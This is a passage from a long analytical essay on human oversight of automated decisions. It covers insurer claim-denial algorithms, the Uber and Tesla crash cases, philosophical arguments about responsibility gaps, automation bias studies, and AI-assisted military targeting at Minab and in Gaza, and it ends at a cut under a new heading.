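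Families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family say the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of an algorithm, and that they paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that he was injured and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies nearly all the allegations about how it made its decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told Becker's that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

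Potter writes that, according to internal documents reported by the news outlet STAT, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If a coordinator has 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, and the target applies to their combined total of 1,000 days, the margin is ten days for all 50 patients. One patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that margin unless others went home early.

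The best-known claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of refusals to approve care in advance were overturned on appeal. Potter adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Even if these figures are right, they don't establish a 90% error rate. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have tested the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

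The 0.2% figure may not describe nH Predict's patients. PBS News Hour, citing federal data, gives the same appeal rate for more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021. But Potter reports that in 2023, Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals.

### What the court has decided so far

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrides state law on Medicare Advantage, but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

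The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but other changes at the company could also have raised the rate. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the work of the company's internal AI review board, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators. These documents should show whether the 1% target existed and how strictly managers enforced it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code.

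*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members were harmed because they paid premiums for a review they did not get. On this theory, even a member whose care UnitedHealth rightly refused could have been harmed. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

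As of September 18, 2026, the docket kept by Georgetown Law lists no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. The court has since asked both sides to propose later deadlines, so that date may move back.

The lawsuit against Cigna is also unresolved. According to The Hospitalist, the plaintiffs say PxDx violates a California rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. A *Minute Order* (2026) from April gives Cigna until December 23 to oppose a class action.

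### Why this is not automation bias

In the trials of doctors given wrong AI advice, the doctors had the case in front of them and could have rejected the advice. A Cigna doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds had no case information to check the software's output against. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex. A doctor who thought one in five of the denials was wrong would still not have known which ten to reject.

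Workload and incentives explain the signatures better than a false belief about the software does. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. If the reports about naviHealth are right, a coordinator there could have known that a patient needed more time and still have had a strong reason to stick to the software's estimate. Cigna's arrangement takes away the time and information that doctors need for a review, while naviHealth's reportedly penalises staff for acting on what a review finds. Either arrangement makes oversight a formality, even if every reviewer understands the software perfectly.

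Training doctors about automation bias, or showing them how confident the software is, would do little if they have only a second per claim. Some Cigna doctors may have signed because they thought the list was sound, so their beliefs could still matter, but the reporters spoke to too few of them to tell.

Cigna told van Terheyden, in a letter signed by a doctor, that his test was not "medically necessary". If a matching rule made that decision, Cigna should have told him so. Cigna could fairly argue that such a simple rule needs no doctor, since Medicare also uses software to stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but Medicare's software does not reject claims on medical grounds.

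### California's law and the Medicare trial

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The software also must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that press insurers to show that AI supports rather than replaces human judgement in these reviews. Such laws would probably not have helped Lokken much, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage.

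The federal government has meanwhile brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which it runs itself and where doctors seldom needed advance approval. A trial called WISeR began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and a clinician must review every denial. Medicare's contractors then pay or refuse the bill according to the company's decision (text reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026).

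The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20% according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for records of the trial. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. The first safeguard is weak. If patients appealed 12% of denials and won 80% of those appeals, as in Medicare Advantage, the company would keep about 90% of its payments. Losing the payment also only cancels the gain from a wrong denial, without adding a penalty.

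Early results from Texas suggest that the clinicians there do more than sign. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and 84% after physicians at the vendor, Cohere Health, reviewed them. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first (22 of every 38). Some of these requests may have been approved because doctors sent in missing documents. The final rate was still below the 92% that AASM, a sleep medicine association, cites for Medicare Advantage nationally.

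Other vendors did worse. The records EFF obtained show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Medicare officials wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters. They also told the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three days. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for some procedures that used to be finished in about two.

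Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first half of 2026, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so a general fall in care is an unlikely explanation. Because the data include patients who are not on Medicare, the effect on Medicare patients could be larger.

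The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may also come from doctors who stopped submitting requests because of the paperwork, which leaves their patients with no denial to appeal.

### Can the law make a doctor decide?

Requiring a doctor to make the decision would have changed little at Cigna, where a doctor already signed each denial. Some executives there wondered whether PxDx was legal, and the company's lawyers approved it. SB 1120 is stronger than such a rule because it specifies what the doctor must consider, but an insurer could still show the doctor the patient's history without allowing time to read it.

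Regulators could check for this by requiring insurers to report how many claims each doctor denies and how many hours the doctor spends on them. Cigna already counted its doctors' denials for the monthly scorecards. Regulators could use the figures to identify a doctor who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, but not to tell whether a doctor who averaged five minutes reviewed the claims well.

Giving doctors time to read the file may not be enough either. The second doctor who reviewed van Terheyden's claim cited his records and still upheld the denial. The reviewer who overruled Cigna did not work for the company. Regulators could have such independent reviewers examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. This would also show the error rate, which the *Lokken* figures cannot.

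Proper review would cost money, as Muney objected. Reviewing a $135 claim would cost more than denying it saves, so insurers would probably go back to paying many small claims without question, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014. Patients would get fewer wrongful bills, but premiums would have to cover some unnecessary tests.

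## The Tempe test-car death and the argument over responsibility gaps

Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Unlike a Cigna doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds, who had no chance to check them, she had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg, 49, crossed the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the car struck Herzberg, who died at the scene.

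The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No evasive action |
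| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No evasive action |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No evasive action |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon assumed to be travelling along the next lane | No evasive action |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Held off braking for one second |
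| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it was too late, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

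The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

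### The operator and her employer

The NTSB found that Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also listed failings by Uber that contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in less than a year, which gave it good reason to expect more violations. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called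 the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as typical of automation complacency, but the timing does not fit that description well. She put her phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the show was playing before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull trip. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so the complacency may have built up over months.

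### One guilty plea

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradict this. The phone in the console was outside the camera's view, so there is some doubt about what she was looking at. If she was reading work messages, Uber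 would bear more of the blame, but she would still not have been watching the road.

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That was no longer accurate, because she also had to use a tablet after Uber removed the second operator. But she had nothing to do on the tablet in the last 19 minutes of the trip, so the extra duty does not explain the crash.

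### A Florida jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

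McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much", according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025). Tesla's side argued that the dropped phone was the only cause, because he had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing (Michigan Public, 2025). The earlier trips suggest that the phone mattered, but they don't show that the car's design was irrelevant, because a crash can require both a distracted driver and a car that lets him stay distracted.

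In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, which it said had not done enough to keep drivers from misusing Autopilot. Reuters (2025) gives the figures behind Tesla's bill:

0.33 × $129 million in compensation + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, rejecting Tesla's argument that McGee deserved sole blame, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed. In July, business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida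 AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In September, Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)).

The two cases ended differently partly because they were in different kinds of court. The criminal court in Arizona could convict or acquit its one defendant. The civil jury in Florida could assign a percentage of fault to each party, including a driver who was not on trial. Uber settled, so no jury divided the fault for the Tempe crash.

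### How well "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez

In Elish's metaphor, the operator protects a company by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Htin applies the metaphor to Vasquez in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin argues that people who passively monitor a reliable machine disengage and look for stimulation, and that prosecuting her excused the design's failures.

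The term fits only in part. Vasquez had no say in the software, the disabled brakes or the size of the crew. But she could have stopped the car, and she had been trained to watch for this kind of hazard. The term would fit much better if she had been watching the road, relied on the car to warn her, and then been prosecuted for reacting too slowly to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

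"Absolved" is also too strong a word for Uber, which paid a settlement and lost its permission to test in Arizona. The NTSB also severely criticized the company in public. Still, no one at Uber faced a charge for the decisions that had made a pedestrian's life depend on one person's attention. An operator can deserve blame and also shield others from it, so the Tempe operator's guilt does not settle whether she served as a crumple zone.

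### The argument that nobody is to blame

In Tempe there were several people to blame. The philosophers who write about responsibility gaps claim that in some cases there will be nobody. Andreas Matthias made the argument about learning machines in general in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Its main steps are:

1. People can fairly be blamed for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
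2. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data and experience, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control it.
3. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. Some harms caused by learning systems will therefore be harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Sparrow argued by elimination that no one could be held responsible if a weapon that picks its own targets did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they could not have predicted its choice. The commander who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, since someone must be answerable for deaths in war. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept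 the responsibility gap.

The argument depends heavily on what people must be able to foresee to be blamed. Uber could easily have predicted that its software would sometimes misclassify people, and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, even though it could not have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then as a bicycle. Similarly, someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose is to blame for a bite even if they did not know whom it would bite. If being able to foresee the kind of harm is enough for blame, the argument's second step rules out far fewer people than Matthias and Sparrow thought.

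Uber also had more control than its technical difficulties suggested. It resumed testing nine months after the crash, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had solved the radar conflict, turned Volvo's braking back on, restored the second operator and installed cameras that raised an alarm when the driver looked away.

The case is harder when the developer tested a system carefully and disclosed its limits, the deployer respected them, and the system still kills someone in a way nobody had reason to expect. One view is that this is simply an accident, like a death from an undetectable flaw in a bridge. Those who argue that responsibility gaps exist reply that bridges do not make choices. If a human driver had made the same choice as the car, people could have asked the driver for reasons and perhaps assigned blame. When software makes that choice, the harm is the same but there is no driver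 to blame.

### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems. The table pairs each with an example from another case.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A carefully tested car kills in a way nobody had reason to expect |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those it affects | Dutch caseworkers could not tell parents why the model had selected them |
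| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to a public forum | The Dutch tax authority gave its regulator wrong or incomplete answers about nationality |
| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that preventing the harm is their job, and can do it | Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager |

Separating the responsibility gaps is useful because only the gap in culpability requires deciding whether anyone would deserve blame for an unforeseeable death. An employer can appoint a safety manager, or give caseworkers the reasons for a selection, without first settling that question.

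### Two replies

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap. In his view, holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding their reasons, or imposing a sanction, and people already adapt these practices to cases of incomplete control, as when parents answer for much of what their children do. After a machine causes harm, people can still demand reasons from those who built and used it and make them repair the damage. They can also direct some of the same responses at the machine, by correcting or restricting it.

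Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society decides how much risk of failure to tolerate. A maker who fails to meet that standard is to blame. If the maker meets it and someone still dies, the death results from a risk that public authorities chose to allow, and those authorities can be asked to defend that choice.

This is a strong reply, but it works only where a standard exists. At the time of the Tempe crash, the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving, and Arizona did not assess developers' safety plans before letting them test. Simpson and Müller's argument is therefore better at explaining how a government could close the gap than at showing that no gap existed.

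John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs someone, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for a harm they could not have avoided. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people that burden.

Kentucky's bail reform offers some indirect support. If Albright is right, judges set more lenient bail partly because they could share the blame for a bad release with the official recommendation. But the same relief would be harmful if it let people escape blame for harm they could easily have prevented. The Tempe crash involved no tragic choice in Danaher's sense, since Uber could have kept a second operator in the car without sacrificing anyone. An organisation that wants to avoid blame also has a reason to present ordinary carelessness as a tragic choice.

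### When a person approves the machine's choice

With a fully autonomous machine, the search for a responsible person has to start with those who built it or chose to use it. Adding a person who approves each recommendation can make responsibility harder to assign, even though every decision then has a named approver, because control and foresight may be split between people. A developer may know that 5% of recommendations are wrong but not which ones, while the reviewer sees the individual case but may not know how the system tends to fail. Neither is clearly to blame for a particular mistake, but the reviewer is much easier to identify. A reviewer who approves a recommendation without reading it is at fault for not reading it, which is a different fault from choosing the wrong outcome.

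Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error by a person who defers to a machine is morally worse than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide. The person's role is to weigh the considerations for and against harming this particular individual. A reviewer who says only that the system is usually right gives a reason to trust the system but does not justify the decision to the person harmed. This applies most strongly to life-and-death decisions, such as military targeting.

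Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, which can amount to negligence. In the strong form, they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Suppose software classes a lump in a patient's lung as harmless. The radiologist notices its irregular edges and the patient's history of smoking, both well-known warning signs, and judges that the lump is probably not harmless, but sends the patient home, assuming the software knows better. Jovchevski and colleagues think this fails the patient and compromises the radiologist's autonomy, because the radiologist is acting against a judgement he or she still holds.

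They make a weaker claim about people who are unsure of their own judgement. Deferring once may be reasonable for them, but someone who keeps trusting a system after repeated errors may have stopped revising their beliefs in response to evidence. Employers can contribute to this by demanding a long justification for every disagreement, until staff no longer feel entitled to decide.

Strong automation bias is hard to tell from good sense. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with an AI's help. In 67 cases they gave up their own judgement for the AI's, which made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Only the 38 count as automation bias, though the experts did the same thing in all 67. Whether they were wrong to defer should depend on what they knew at the time, and they could not know how each case would turn out.

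Another of their examples passes that test. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is likely to repay, but an AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data included too few people with this kind of income, but defers to the AI anyway. The officer has ignored a specific reason for doubt, which is a fault even if the applicant later defaults.

Jovchevski and colleagues do not count deference as automation bias when it comes from an impossible workload or from fear. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk scores were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. People who expect to become moral crumple zones may therefore defer more to the system. Htin points out that social workers can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a tragedy follows,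 or for enforcing bias if they follow a score that discriminates.

### Experiments on blame

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues published experiments in 2020 in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, so the public may have been too easy on Uber's software. The Florida jury also put most of the fault on the human, but it had heard the evidence at length and may have been right.

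These participants judged other people, whereas *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people themselves feel when software limits their options. In the experiment, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI had left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine emergencies, the AI never removed the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

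People who had only one available action felt less responsible for a drone crash than people who had more options. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. The one-option group could also reject the action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. It was reasonable for them to feel less responsible, given how little control they had. They also reported knowing less about the situation and having less causal influence over the crash.

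Although these people felt less responsible, all the groups held the developer about equally responsible. The results for the AI are less clear. The abstract reports no change in how responsible people thought it was, but the analysis found a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. The crash was simulated and harmed nobody, and the experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much blame they deserved.

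Limiting the overseer's options improved accuracy only when a single action was left. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether human oversight should be required when the safest design leaves the overseer nothing to decide. In that case, the deployer could let the system act alone and take responsibility for any crashes.

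## The Minab school strike and machine-assisted targeting

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces had probably carried out the strike. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, notes that missile fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war.

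The number of deaths is still uncertain. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 US senators cited reports of at least 175. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

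### An entry that nobody corrected

The school building was once part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Just Security describes reports that officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, took the strike's coordinates from that entry without checking that it was still correct.

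The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times but never updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

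The Decoder adds, citing the New York Times, that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, but its age can't be the whole explanation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An image from 2019 should therefore also have shown a school to anyone who considered that possibility.

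### The dispute over AI's part

The American military planned much of the campaign with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

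Whether Maven contributed to the strike on the school is a separate question. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor in March that humans were to blame. They said the compound came from a target list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

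In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, they said overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this account, because the officials described several causes and the Pentagon has published no findings.

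Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this function as a fix for the gap that led to the strike. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't suggest that Palantir had told anyone Maven already performed it.

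These accounts are mostly compatible, because Semafor's sources explained where the error came from and Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it. They may conflict on how the school became a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. That recommendation would still fit Semafor's account if Maven drew it from the old list.

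In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). That intelligence was presumably recent. It could have moved the site up the list while the old entry made the building look military, but this is speculation that only the Pentagon's records could settle.

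Bloomberg's sources probably had better evidence than Semafor's, who spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But officials under investigation may have an interest in putting some of the blame on software.

### How an old error becomes an approved target

The strike could have happened without any software malfunctioning. Suppose a database lists a school as part of a naval base. A targeting program attaches coordinates, suggests a missile and puts the building on a list. A military lawyer confirms that a naval base is a lawful target, and a commander approves the strike. Each later step handles the database entry correctly, but no one checks whether it is true. Just Security suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old classification by making it look carefully analyzed when it was not.

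Adding more reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same entry. Suppose three people each look at a recent photograph, and each has a 10% chance of missing the school. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If all three read only the database entry, they will all miss it.

Speed then multiplies the errors:

wrong targets approved = targets × share with a wrong entry × share of those that reviewers miss

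Suppose one entry in 200 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. If a command reviews 100 targets a day and its reviewers miss 20% of the wrong entries, it approves one wrong target every ten days. If it reviews 1,000 a day and its rushed reviewers miss 80%, it approves four wrong targets a day, which is 40 times as many with the same database error rate.

A faster system doesn't have to weaken review if the command spends the time saved on checking targets. But the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have done that checking. Erfan reports that it had reduced its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the team at CENTCOM from ten people to one. Working three 40-hour weeks before the war, that one person would have had about seven minutes to review each of the first day's 1,000 targets.

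The former Pentagon adviser Larry Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. These errors are older than AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

If CENTCOM staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they made an omission error, and automation bias is a plausible cause. But the senators' letter cites a report that the system did contain warnings about dated intelligence on the targets, and that personnel ignored the warnings for "expediency". Both reports could be true if the warnings were in a different program, or if they covered so many targets that they did not single out Minab.

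### What a reviewer would have needed

The table lists five checks that could have exposed the error, drawing on reports by The Decoder, Just Security, Albergotti and Erfan.

| Check | What it could have shown | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note from 2019 | The building had become a school | It stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| A recent satellite image | Separate walls, entrances and a playground | Officers did not compare the entry with one |
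| An internet search | The school's online presence | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the database |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | The entry was out of date | It is unclear whether CENTCOM asked for this |
| Review by a civilian-protection specialist | Civilians were at risk | No specialist reviewed the site |

Albergotti writes that reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. This may be too generous, because one recent image should have been enough to raise doubt. Imagery from December 2025 that Amnesty International (2026) analysed shows the school walled off and people standing in front of it.

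However, the neighbouring base was still in use, and the same imagery shows what are probably new guard positions there. A reviewer who asked only whether the site was military would have found good evidence that it was. The reviewer needed to ask about this particular building and see when someone had last confirmed what it was.

Some targeting experts have proposed using software to compare target lists with public maps automatically and send any conflicts to a person. CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such checks would probably catch a school with a website, but they could put a school without one at greater risk if staff come to treat the lack of an alert as clearance.

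### Lavender and the 20-second check

The software at Minab seems to have passed on a human error, but in Gaza the Israeli army reportedly used a program that made errors of its own. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers did this although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

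If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the people Lavender marked were not militants. Spending 20 seconds on each person would have taken about 206 hours in total:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

The check would also have caught a mistake only when the program had marked a woman. It could not have distinguished a militant from a male civilian with a similar name or phone records. Not everyone on the list was targeted in a strike, so fewer than 3,700 people would have been wrongly attacked.

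The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This does not quite contradict the officers, because analysts could have been required to examine each target and still have spent only 20 seconds on it. The Brennan Center reports that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. That supports the claim that the systems made errors, but not the claim that examinations took 20 seconds, which rests on anonymous testimony. The army could help settle the matter by releasing records of how long its analysts spent on each target.

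The remedies would differ too. A recent photograph could have corrected the entry for the school in Minab. Reviewers of Lavender's output would have needed separate evidence about each person, which takes far longer to gather, because a photograph can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

### What the law requires of a commander

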